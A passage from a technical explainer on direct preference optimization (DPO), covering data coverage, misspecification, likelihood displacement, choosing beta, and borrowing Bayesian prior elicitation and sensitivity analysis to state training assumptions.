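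In the South African example, suppose the data compare only "Ramaphosa" and "Zuma". With $\beta = 1$, DPO's loss is lowest when the policy makes "Ramaphosa" 4.4 times as likely as "Zuma". Allowing for rounding, this is true of a policy that outputs "I am not sure" 20% of the time, "Ramaphosa" 65% and "Zuma" 15%, and also of one that outputs "I am not sure" 90% of the time, "Ramaphosa" 8% and "Zuma" 2%. The reference policy doesn't help to choose between them, because it enters the loss only through the log-ratios of compared responses.

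*What Matters in Data for DPO?* includes a theorem that a training step doesn't change the probability of a response that the training data doesn't cover. For this to hold for all such responses, the step must move probability only among the covered ones. Real models share parameters between responses, so training on one pair can change the probability of any text.

Responses from other models formally satisfy the support condition, because a language model gives every text some probability unless its sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. But a dataset with one pair per prompt leaves out nearly every response the trained model might generate. For example, two Qwen models generated all the responses for Olmo 3's reasoning model, so the votes affect that model's own typical answers only through what those answers have in common with Qwen's.

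Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, treat coverage as a matter of degree. They assume that, for some constant $C$, the average squared error in a policy's scores is at most $C$ times as large on the target policy's responses as on the responses in the data. If the target policy gives an answer 60% of the time and the data contain it 2% of the time, a $C$ of 30 is enough for that answer. A much smaller $C$ may be enough if scores depend on a few features that other responses also have. Their bound on the distance between the learned policy and the target grows with $C$. The bound also requires that a single policy the model can represent fit every pair as well as possible. When that holds, the target doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data.

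### When the model cannot represent the true scores

A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so DPO's flexible-policy premise fails and the model can produce only some implicit reward functions. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then picks the closest function it can represent. For a single prompt, its implicit reward minimises

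$$\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(P^*(y \succ y')\,\Big\|\,P_r(y \succ y')\Big)$$

over the reward functions $r$ that the model can represent. Here $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times annotators compared the pair, $P^*$ is the true chance of each vote and $P_r$ is the chance that $r$ predicts. If the true scores are within the model's range, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the counts act as weights, much as a straight line fitted to a curve follows the part of the curve with the most data points.

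Their example has three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, with true scores of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it cannot raise the probability of $y_1$ without lowering that of $y_2$. The implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, apart from a shared constant, and no value of $\theta$ reproduces the differences between the true scores.

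Suppose nearly all comparisons are between $y_1$ and $y_3$. Annotators correctly prefer $y_1$ 73% of the time, because it scores 1 point higher. DPO matches this rate by setting $\beta\theta$ to 1, which also sets the implicit reward of $y_2$ to $-1$. The trained policy therefore predicts that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ 88% of the time, while the true figure is 27%. The table shows the policies for $\beta = 1$, with the remaining comparisons split equally between the other two pairs.

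| Share of comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_3$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| 65% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| 90% | 54% | 16% | 30% | 1.87 |
| Nearly 100% | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| Best policy this model can represent | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

Above a share of about 65%, training makes the best response less likely, and the average score falls below the reference policy's 2.00. This happens even though the annotators make no systematic mistakes, the votes are unlimited, and the reference policy covers every response. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that full coverage is not enough for DPO to succeed. The older two-stage method would reach the result in the last row if its reward model learned the true scores, because reinforcement learning then searches for the best policy within the model's range.

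This example shows only that the failure is possible. A model with billions of parameters is far more flexible than one with a single parameter, and nobody has measured how closely such a model can represent the true scores. Two-stage training also loses its advantage if the reward model has its own limitations.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, gives each recorded response an adjustable correction $\delta$ and trains the corrections together with the policy:

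$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w)-\hat r_\theta(y_l)+\delta_w-\delta_l\big)$$

A penalty with weight $\lambda$ discourages corrections that would change which policy is best. In the example, the permitted corrections add the same number to the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$ and any number to the score of $y_3$. The true scores 2, 3 and 1 then equal the implicit rewards $-0.5$, $0.5$ and 0 plus the corrections 2.5, 2.5 and 1. The policy gives $y_2$ a probability of 51% and reaches an average score of 2.20 however often each pair is compared, as long as the comparisons link all three responses. This average is below 2.42 because the method relies on an approximation that is accurate only for large $\beta$.

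Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions across many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro's own questions narrowed the gap between DPO and AuxDPO, which scored 46.6% and 52.0%.

These gains don't establish that AuxDPO works for the reason given. A language model usually has many more parameters than the dataset has responses, so generally only all-zero corrections satisfy the constraint exactly, and these turn AuxDPO back into DPO. With a weak penalty, the corrections can fit individual votes without any change in the policy. The results therefore depend on $\lambda$, and the improvement could come partly from the corrections fitting noisy votes.

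### What the chosen and rejected responses imply

When a rule labels the pairs, DPO still has a definite target, by the theorem from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* mentioned earlier. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the preferred (chosen) responses and $\pi_l$ that of the rejected ones. If the dataset draws the two independently, DPO's minimum is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

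The independence condition generally fails when annotators vote, because whether a response wins depends on its opponent. If the three South African answers were equally common in the data and $\beta$ were 1, the formula would give "Ramaphosa" 63%, but DPO's actual target would be 68%.

The condition does hold for pairs like those of Olmo 3's reasoning model, because the two models generate their responses separately. Suppose the stronger model generates "Ramaphosa" 90% of the time, "I am not sure" 8% and "Zuma" 2%, and the weaker model generates them 30%, 10% and 60% of the time. DPO's target gives "Ramaphosa" 84% with $\beta = 1$ and 95% with $\beta = 0.5$, which is more than the stronger model's 90%. The implicit reward measures how much more typical a response is of the stronger model than of the weaker one, which coincides with quality only where the two models differ in quality.

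In the paper's experiments, a reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on different pairs of these responses. On UltraFeedback prompts, when they kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the preferred one in steps, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 25.8 to 36.5. When they kept the best response as the preferred one and varied the rejected one, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5.

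Improving the preferred response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so the two effects were tested separately. Raising the quality of the preferred responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same preferred responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

Another theorem covers the case where the preferred responses stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. For small $\beta$, each DPO step then approximately imitates the preferred responses, with a mild KL penalty. In models trained on UltraFeedback, DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and imitation scored 35.8. With a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0 for DPO and 18.7 for imitation.

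### Weak answers paired with weaker ones

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve. Its formula gives this limit when $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, since the target is then $\pi_w$. In other cases the target can be better than either source of responses. Suppose the reference model outputs "Ramaphosa" 60% of the time, "I am not sure" 20% and "Zuma" 20%. A weaker model that outputs them 40%, 20% and 40% of the time supplies the preferred responses, and an even weaker one, at 20%, 20% and 60%, supplies the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred responses would lower the share of "Ramaphosa" to 40%, whereas DPO with $\beta = 1$ raises it to 78%.

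Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this idea with real models. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer the answers of Qwen 2.5 3B to those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The trained model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3B model averaged 57.5. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0. The labels in the Qwen pairs assumed that the larger model's answer is better, and GPT-4o's judgments matched them on 80.5% of the pairs.

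A smaller experiment shows how far a model can extrapolate the difference between preferred and rejected responses. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the number to 4.4. Training it to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two raised the number to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The training responses contained nothing like this, so the comparisons did not determine how good such a response was.

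Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The difference between a better teacher and a worse one points towards the right answer on average, even if both are worse than the student. In high dimensions, the teachers' errors are unlikely to align with the student's. However, the guarantee holds only for a limited amount of training, because the student eventually starts to learn the teachers' errors.

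Geng and colleagues trained on paired responses from all 21 combinations of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Performance rose with the quality gap between the two responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the preferred responses were about as good as the student's own, improving them further added little. This seems to contradict *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which started from the same model and found gains of 7 to 9 points from better preferred responses. The choice of tests may partly explain the difference. Those gains were on AlpacaEval 2, while scores on general knowledge and mathematics rose by at most 3 points. Geng and colleagues average over many tests of the second kind.

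### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can improve while both responses lose probability. Sometimes the preferred response should lose probability. For example, "I am not sure" beats "Zuma" in 73% of votes, but DPO's target lowers the probability of "I am not sure" from 20% to 17% because "Ramaphosa" is better still. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives that, to a first approximation, a training step makes a response more likely only if its true win rate exceeds the rate the current policy predicts.

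That rule can't explain every case. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one preferred token and one rejected token, and the probability of the preferred token still fell. They call this likelihood displacement. It happens because a language model computes a token's logit as the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) of a hidden vector for the text so far and a fixed-length vector for the token. If training adjusted each token's logit separately, a step would always make the preferred token more likely.

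In a simplified example with two-number vectors, a model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never". Training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is $(-1, 1)$. Each token's logit changes by the inner product of its own vector with that direction.

| Token | Vector | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | $(2, 1)$ | 85% | −1 | 24% |
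| "Never" | $(3, 0)$ | 10% | −3 | 0.4% |
| "Yes" | $(-2, 1)$ | 5% | +3 | 76% |

"No" is now about 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the loss has fallen. But "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and the remainder happens to point towards "Yes".

Real models behaved in much the same way. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. In other cases it shifted to harmless variants, such as the same word with a space before it. Replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results.

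The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training instead lowered Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

They also derived a similarity score, CHES, that can identify risky pairs before training. It adds up the hidden vectors along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. On UltraFeedback, training on subsets with higher scores lowered the preferred responses' log-probability more, while training on those with the lowest scores raised it. Word-level similarity did not predict the drops. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the damage. Adding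 an imitation term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

Displacement is often harmless, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, since DPO regularly improves general instruction following. But *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both preferred and rejected responses also lost probability on held-out test data. Geng and colleagues saw both probabilities fall in the two combinations that made their model worse, where Qwen 72B supplied the preferred responses and Qwen 32B or 14B supplied the rejected ones. They suggest that training was lowering the probability of answers much better than the model's own. The data for Olmo 3's reasoning model avoid that problem by taking rejected answers from a very small model.

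How long training continues also matters. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarize Reddit posts, once with DPO's logistic loss and once with IPO's squared loss. Both versions reached their best quality after a similar number of steps. The logistic version then collapsed, and the log-probabilities of both responses fell sharply. The squared version stayed stable. By the end, the average gap in log-ratio was 73 for the logistic loss and 4.7 for the squared loss. The logistic curve is nearly flat at such a large gap, so the loss is almost the same for good and bad policies. Stopping early would have avoided most of the difference, which is consistent with the similar results of DPO and IPO in tuned comparisons.

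A developer who monitors only the loss could miss all of this. Zhang and Ranganath explain that a change to the model can improve its ranking of recorded pairs while shifting probability towards worse responses, because the recorded pairs may be rare in the model's own output. They recommend using the win rate of newly generated responses to decide when to stop training.

### Do on-policy responses match human perception?

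Training usually works better with on-policy data, which are responses the current policy has just generated. One explanation is that these data cover the responses whose probabilities matter most. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) propose a psychological explanation that extends KTO's use of prospect theory. In experiments with gambles, people overestimated the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimated the chance of typical ones. Liu and colleagues argue that training should sample responses as often as people perceive the model to produce them. If people misjudge responses as they misjudge gambles, on-policy sampling comes closer to this than sampling from a better or worse model.

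The theory led to two changes that work with DPO, KTO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The first replaces the reference policy every few steps with the previous version of the trained policy. The second limits the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48. On instruction following with Llama 3 8B, on-policy training had won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as offline training. With both changes, offline training performed as well as on-policy training.

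The result supports the method more than the theory. Like KTO, the theory assumes that findings about money gambles apply to text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, and nobody measured what annotators perceived. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference, which could help simply by letting the policy move further in small steps. The changes also helped in mathematics, where a program checked the answers, so no human perception was involved. With these changes, a small Qwen model that received new samples only every 64 steps matched one that received them at every step.

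Even with the changes, results were significantly worse on the quarter of offline responses to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability, averaging below about 0.70 per token. This fits the coverage explanation at least as well as the psychological one. Developers can compute the average probability per token before training.

DPO also assumes a fixed reference policy, so updating the reference breaks that assumption. In the two-answer example with an 80% majority and $\beta = 1$, DPO's target raises A from 10% to 31%. If the policy reached that target and then served as the reference for another round of training on the same votes, A would rise to 64%, and a third round would raise it to 88%. Humanline updates the reference long before training reaches such a target, so its final policy depends on when training stops as well as on $\beta$ and the votes.

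## How could developers state their assumptions before training?

Before training, developers turn most of their assumptions into a few numbers, such as $\beta$ and the number of training steps. Someone who reads those numbers later can't tell how much disagreement the developer expected among annotators, or how far the developer meant a majority to move the model. Bayesian statisticians have a similar problem. Every unknown quantity in their models needs a prior, and experts on the subject often can't write one down. Prior elicitation is a structured procedure for turning an expert's knowledge into a prior.

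### How statisticians elicit a prior

Elicitation usually involves a subject expert and an analyst, who asks the questions and does the statistics. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods that go back to the 1960s. In one of the most common, the analyst asks for a median and two quartiles. Suppose the question is how many of 100 annotators would prefer the longer of two answers. The expert first gives the median, a number that the true count is equally likely to fall above or below, say 60. The expert then gives the quartiles by splitting each half in the same way, say at 53 and 67, and checks that the three numbers make sense together.

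The analyst fits a distribution to these answers. A normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10.4 matches all three. The analyst then shows the expert an implication of this distribution, such as a 5% chance that more than 77 annotators would prefer the longer answer. If the expert thinks that is too low, the expert changes the original answers and the analyst refits the distribution.

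The choice of questions matters because people answer some kinds much better than others. Mikkola and colleagues report that people estimate medians better than means when a distribution is lopsided, and that they are poor at judging variances. Analysts also ask more questions than they need to fit a distribution. The extra answers expose inconsistencies, and a compromise among all the answers may represent the expert's knowledge better than an exact fit to fewer of them.

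Another technique uses imaginary data to find out how firmly the expert holds a belief. Suppose the expert's best guess is that 60% of annotators prefer longer answers. The analyst asks how this guess would change if 8 out of 10 new annotators preferred the longer answer. An expert who moves to 70% gives the original guess the same weight as data from 10 annotators, since $(0.6\times 10+8)/20 = 0.7$. An expert who moves only to 62% gives it the same weight as data from 90.

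### Asking about outcomes instead of parameters

The expert in this example could answer because the question was about something people can count, but many parameters have no meaning outside their model. In *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020) therefore ask experts only about outcomes. The analyst divides the possible outcomes into categories and asks the expert for the probability of each. An algorithm then searches for the prior that brings the model's predictions closest to the expert's answers.

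The method also measures how closely the best prior matches the expert's beliefs. With $n$ categories, the measure is roughly $(n-1)/2$ divided by the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the expert's. Suppose an expert gives three outcomes 50%, 30% and 20%. If the model's closest match is 45%, 35% and 20%, the measure is about 150. If its closest match is 20%, 30% and 50%, the measure is below 4. A low value indicates that no prior of the chosen form can express what the expert believes, so the model itself may need to change.

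*PriorWeaver* (Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of question in a study of 17 people who knew ordinary statistics but had never done a Bayesian analysis. They set priors for two models, one predicting exam scores from study time and attendance, the other predicting gym members' weight from height and exercise. They used one tool to spread chips over the possible values of each parameter, and the other, PriorWeaver, to build an imaginary dataset, for example by adding students who rarely attended class and scored badly. PriorWeaver then fitted the model to 100 resampled versions of this dataset and used the spread of the estimates as the prior.

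With the parameter tool, 15 of the 17 participants struggled to express what they knew, and 10 resorted to trial and error. One participant saw that the priors implied exam scores above 100 but didn't know how to rule those scores out. Participants found it easier to express their knowledge in PriorWeaver ($p<0.01$) and said its final priors matched that knowledge better ($p<0.05$). Both tools showed the outcomes the priors implied, so this feedback can't explain the difference. Four participants found PriorWeaver's main chart tedious or hard to learn.

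The sample was small, and most participants were students working on everyday topics with only two predictors. The ratings are also participants' own opinions, and a prior can match someone's beliefs perfectly even when those beliefs are wrong.

### Where elicitation fails

Experts are often overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. In the example, the expert should expect the true number to fall outside the range from 53 to 67 half the time, but an overconfident expert would find it outside much more often. Mikkola and colleagues also list anchoring, where people stay too close to the first number they consider, and warn that people find very small probabilities hard to judge. One safeguard, from a protocol called Cooke's method, is to include questions whose answers the analyst can check, to find out how reliable the expert is.

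Few statisticians use elicitation routinely. Mikkola and colleagues blame a lack of accurate methods that work for any model, tools that fit into popular modelling software, and convincing success stories. They say this is their own assessment, which no systematic study supports. Of the 28 methods they found that are based on questions about outcomes, 27 were tied to a particular type of model. Researchers have also rarely compared elicitation methods, so an analyst has little evidence for choosing between them.

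Elicitation is most useful when the expert knows a lot and the data are limited. Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so even with hundreds of thousands of pairs, they contain little direct evidence of how divided annotators are on any particular question. Someone who has managed annotators may know more about that than the dataset can show.

### Questions a developer could answer

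The rest of this procedure is a proposal. The studies above concern ordinary statistical models, and none of them tested elicitation on preference losses. A developer, or whoever knows the annotators and the product best, would play the expert and answer three questions before training:

- How often will two annotators agree about the same pair of answers?
- How often will one annotator repeat their own judgement?
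- How far should a majority of a given size move the model?

The first two answers are forecasts, and a small batch of repeated judgements could later prove them wrong. Together they also show whether the developer believes DPO's shared-score premise. If everyone has the same chance of choosing answer A, two people should agree as often as one person voting twice. Suppose the developer predicts that two people will agree 68% of the time, but that one person voting twice will give the same answer 90% of the time. This implies that individuals choose their own favourite about 95% of the time, and that about 84% favour A and 16% favour B. The developer therefore expects two groups with different preferences, and training with plain DPO would contradict that forecast.

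The third question asks for a decision, so no data could show that the answer is wrong. But it can be converted into a parameter. In DPO's population target, a majority $p$ multiplies the reference policy's odds by a factor $M$:

$$M = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{\log M}$$

If 90% agreement should multiply the odds tenfold, $\beta$ is $\log 9/\log 10$, or about 0.95.

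As in ordinary elicitation, it helps to ask the developer more questions than are needed to fit $\beta$. Suppose the developer also wants a 60% majority to double the odds. That requires a $\beta$ of 0.58, so no single value satisfies both requests. A compromise $\beta$ of 0.93 would multiply the odds by about 1.5 for the 60% majority and 10.5 for the 90% majority, which the developer may find close enough.

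Other answers would rule out DPO. If the developer wants even a unanimous vote to multiply the odds by no more than 100, no value of $\beta$ will work, because DPO's target has no such limit. IPO can meet this limit with a $\tau$ of 0.11, although a 90% majority would then multiply the odds by 40 instead of 10. The analyst could also ask whether 800 votes out of 1,000 should move the model further than 8 out of 10. If the developer says yes, DPO alone is not enough, because its target depends only on the share of votes.

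### Checking a beta of 0.1

Many developers will instead start with a value of $\beta$ from an earlier recipe. A prior predictive check shows what such settings imply about outcomes. Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth (2019), in *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science*, trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 called it the device of imaginary results. The analyst first chooses a quantity and decides which values would be implausible, then draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, and counts how often implausible values occur. In a reading experiment, for instance, Schad and colleagues treat times below 50 milliseconds or above 2,000 as extreme, and a prior that often produces such times needs changing.

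These checks can reveal strong assumptions behind settings that look harmless. In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) simulated data from a model that predicts yes-or-no outcomes from several factors, with the same moderate prior on each factor's effect. With two factors, the share of "yes" outcomes varied widely across the simulated datasets. With 15 factors, most datasets were almost all "yes" or almost all "no", so the individually weak priors together amounted to a strong prediction.

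The same kind of check works on DPO's common default, a $\beta$ of 0.1. If 80% of annotators prefer one answer to another, DPO's target multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred answer by $4^{10}$, or about a million. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers include a caveat, such as advice to check a recent source, and annotators care only about whether an answer has one. The table shows how often DPO's target would include a caveat.

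| Annotators who prefer a caveat | Odds multiplied by, $\beta=0.1$ | Answers with a caveat, $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.4 | 88% | 60% | 55% |
| 65% | 490 | 99.8% | 78% | 66% |
| 80% | 1 million | 99.9999% | 94% | 81% |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | over 99.9999% | 98.8% | 91% |

Suppose the developer expects these four levels of agreement to be equally common, and decided beforehand that when a majority of 90% or less prefers a style, the model should use that style in at most 99% of its answers. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the model exceeds this limit in three out of four cases, while with 0.5 or 0.95 it never does.

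A $\beta$ of 0.1 may still suit a developer who wants the model to follow the majority almost every time. The check shows that choosing this value amounts to requesting that behavior for all but the narrowest majorities, since a majority of only 56% is enough to multiply the odds tenfold.

The check depends on asking about a kind of answer rather than an exact text. Multiplying the odds between two particular 200-token answers by a million changes the ratio of their average token probabilities by only 7%, and few developers could say whether that is too much. But they can picture the share of answers that include a caveat, and later measure it. Annotators also care about other qualities, so the effect on caveats alone would be harder to predict than the table suggests.

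### Early stopping as a second assumption

Training usually stops before the model reaches DPO's target, so a developer who is happy with a model trained at $\beta = 0.1$ may be relying more on when training stopped than on the value of $\beta$.

Suppose every prompt has two answers, the same number of votes and its own adjustable log-odds, which ordinary gradient descent updates. A developer trains with $\beta = 0.1$ and stops early, when the odds of an answer favored by 80% of votes have grown tenfold. Training to the end with $\beta = 0.60$ would give the same result for that majority, but not for majorities of other sizes.

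| Majority | Odds multiplied by, $\beta=0.1$, stopped early | Odds multiplied by, $\beta=0.60$, trained to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 22 | 38 |
| 99% | 43 | 2,100 |
| 100% | 46 | No limit |

Early in training, DPO moves the log-odds almost in proportion to the majority's lead, as IPO's target does. The stopped model in the table is nearly identical to one trained to the end with IPO and a $\tau$ of 0.13. By stopping early, the developer has in effect chosen a different rule for turning majorities into probabilities, so anyone who knew only the loss and $\beta$ would predict the wrong policy.

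Real models share parameters between prompts and use more complicated optimisers, so the numbers would differ. Stopping also doesn't limit the change in every pair. In an example from *MaPPO*, two answers to a question about a printer were both correct, and a reward model scored them 0.95 and 0.91. The preferred answer's log-probability was 29 higher than the other's before training and 322 higher after DPO. That is an increase of 293, whereas an 80% majority would justify an increase of about 14 at a $\beta$ of 0.1. A pair with a single label has no finite target, so only the stopping point and the other training data limit how far apart its answers' log-probabilities move.

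A developer's statement would therefore need to cover both $\beta$ and the stopping rule. The simplest way to cover both is to say how far majorities of different sizes should have moved the model by the end of training.

### A loss with an explicit prior

MaPPO puts an estimate of answer quality directly into the loss. A reward model scores both answers between 0 and 1, and $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's:

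$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MaPPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho_\theta(y_w)-\Delta\,\beta\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

When $\Delta$ is 1, this is DPO. When the reward model scores the two answers almost equally, training pushes the loser down much less. In the printer example $\Delta$ is 0.04, so the initial push on the loser is 4% as strong as under DPO.

The change mainly kept the preferred answer from losing probability. Its log-probability rose from −14 to −10 under MaPPO but fell to −122 under DPO. On held-out pairs with a $\Delta$ of at most 0.1, the preferred answer lost probability 78% of the time under DPO and 23% under MaPPO.

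But the two printer answers still ended up 311 apart, almost as far as under DPO. For any $\Delta$ above zero, the loss keeps falling as the loser's probability approaches zero, so the formula doesn't support *MaPPO*'s argument that the loss keeps this difference bounded. Stating in the loss that two answers are nearly equal in quality therefore doesn't make the trained model treat them that way.

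MaPPO improved benchmark scores for all seven models tested. With Qwen2.5 7B, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 32.0 under DPO to 38.2, and the ArenaHard score from 45.5 to 59.2. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AlpacaEval gain was only 0.6. A few scores fell slightly when MaPPO modified SimPO or a version of DPO that collects new answers between rounds. On 1,000 prompts, human raters preferred the MaPPO model's answers 59% of the time. GPT-4.1 preferred them 53% of the time. Chance could explain that result for a single model, but the three other Qwen sizes in the same test gave similar results.

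$\Delta$ is probably not a prior in the statistical sense. The reward model that supplied it also picked the winners and losers, by choosing the best and worst of eight answers, so $\Delta$ is not independent knowledge from before the labeling. It restores information about the size of each preference, which the win-or-lose label omits.

As with PIPA, better scores don't show that the stated prior is accurate. Scores improved even with a reward model near the bottom of a public ranking, so part of the benefit may come from lowering the probability of rejected responses less. Training with the same $\Delta$ for every pair would help to separate this effect from any benefit of an accurate prior.

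### If beta expresses no belief

Many developers would object that they choose $\beta$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best benchmark score, not to express a belief. At 0.003, the tuned value from Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, a 51% majority would multiply the odds by about 600,000 in the population target. It's hard to imagine anyone giving that answer in an elicitation interview. Beta also multiplies DPO's gradient, so changing it alters how fast the model learns as well as where it would end up. In a short training run, the effect on speed may matter more.

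The objection is a good reason not to set $\beta$ by elicitation alone. Nothing in the elicitation research suggests that training with $\beta = 0.95$ would give better benchmark scores than training with a tuned value, and it could easily give worse ones.

The developer's answers are still useful without the conversion into $\beta$. "If 80% of annotators prefer a caveat, about 80% of answers should have one" describes how the trained model should behave. However the developer tunes $\beta$, the learning rate and the stopping point, they can check this goal by sampling answers to prompts where the split among annotators is known and counting the caveats. If 99% of answers have one instead of about 80%, the developer has to change either the settings or the stated goal.

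The order matters, because a developer who sees the 99% first may decide that it was the goal all along. Schad and colleagues give similar advice to scientists who expect to revise their models. They suggest that scientists record, before collecting data, the initial model, the quantities for judging it and the principles for choosing between models.

These questions don't apply when a rule labels every pair, as for Olmo 3's reasoning model, because agreement is 100% by construction and the size of the majority can't matter. Developers could instead predict which differences between the two models that wrote the answers will carry over to the trained model. For example, they might expect better reasoning but not longer answers, and could check the trained model's output for both.

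## How can one test whether a result depends on an assumption?

A developer who has stated an assumption can vary it and record how much the trained model changes. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes the Bayesian version as the study of how much an answer changes when its uncertain inputs change. If a conclusion holds for every plausible version of an input, the developer doesn't need to determine which version is correct. Otherwise, the developer knows which assumption needs evidence.

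The methods for testing this come from ordinary statistics, and applying them to DPO is a proposal. Take the two-answer prompt as a test case, where 80% of annotators prefer A and the reference policy gives A a probability of 10%. DPO with $\beta = 1$ raises that probability to 31%. The conclusion to test is that B remains more likely than A even though most annotators prefer A.

### A range of priors instead of one

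One approach replaces the single prior with a whole class of them. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study classes of the form

$$\pi = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\,q$$

where $\pi_0$ is the prior that the expert gave, $q$ is a "contamination", and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of error the analyst considers possible. The analyst then finds the lowest and highest posterior probability that any prior in the class produces. Statisticians call this global robustness because it covers the whole class, including priors far from the original.

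Suppose the developer allows 10% contamination of the reference policy in the example. The reference probability of A can then lie anywhere between 9% and 19%. Multiplying the odds by 4, based on the votes, gives A between 28% and 48%, so B stays ahead. The order could change only with contamination above 11%, because the reference probability of A could then exceed 20%.

The result depends heavily on which contaminations the class includes. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) repeats Berger's advice that a class should be easy to elicit and compute with, large enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and usable in higher dimensions. The last requirement is hard to meet for text. If every token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about $4\times10^{-20}$. A contamination of 1% could raise that to 1%, so almost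 any answer could rank first. Berger and Berliner also consider narrower classes, such as those that allow only symmetric, single-peaked contaminations. A developer might instead use a short list of reference policies they could equally well have chosen, such as SFT models trained with different random seeds or for different lengths of time.

### Scaling the prior and the data

Local sensitivity measures the effect of small changes to the original prior. It is usually easier to compute than global sensitivity and can be a fair guide to it. Sivaganesan, in *Asymptotics of Some Local and Global Robustness Measures*, finds that the two behave similarly in large samples if the contaminations are reasonably restricted.

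*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) develops a local method for routine use. The analyst raises the prior to a power $\alpha$ close to 1 and rescales it. A power above 1 strengthens the prior, and a power below 1 weakens it. The analyst then does the same to the likelihood, the probability of the data under each value of the parameters. Raising the likelihood to the power 2 is roughly like having twice as many observations.

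Neither step requires fitting the model again. The analyst weights each parameter value already sampled from the original posterior by its prior probability raised to the power $\alpha - 1$. The weighted sample represents the posterior under the changed prior. Kallioinen and colleagues add a check that warns when a few weights dominate and the estimate is unreliable.

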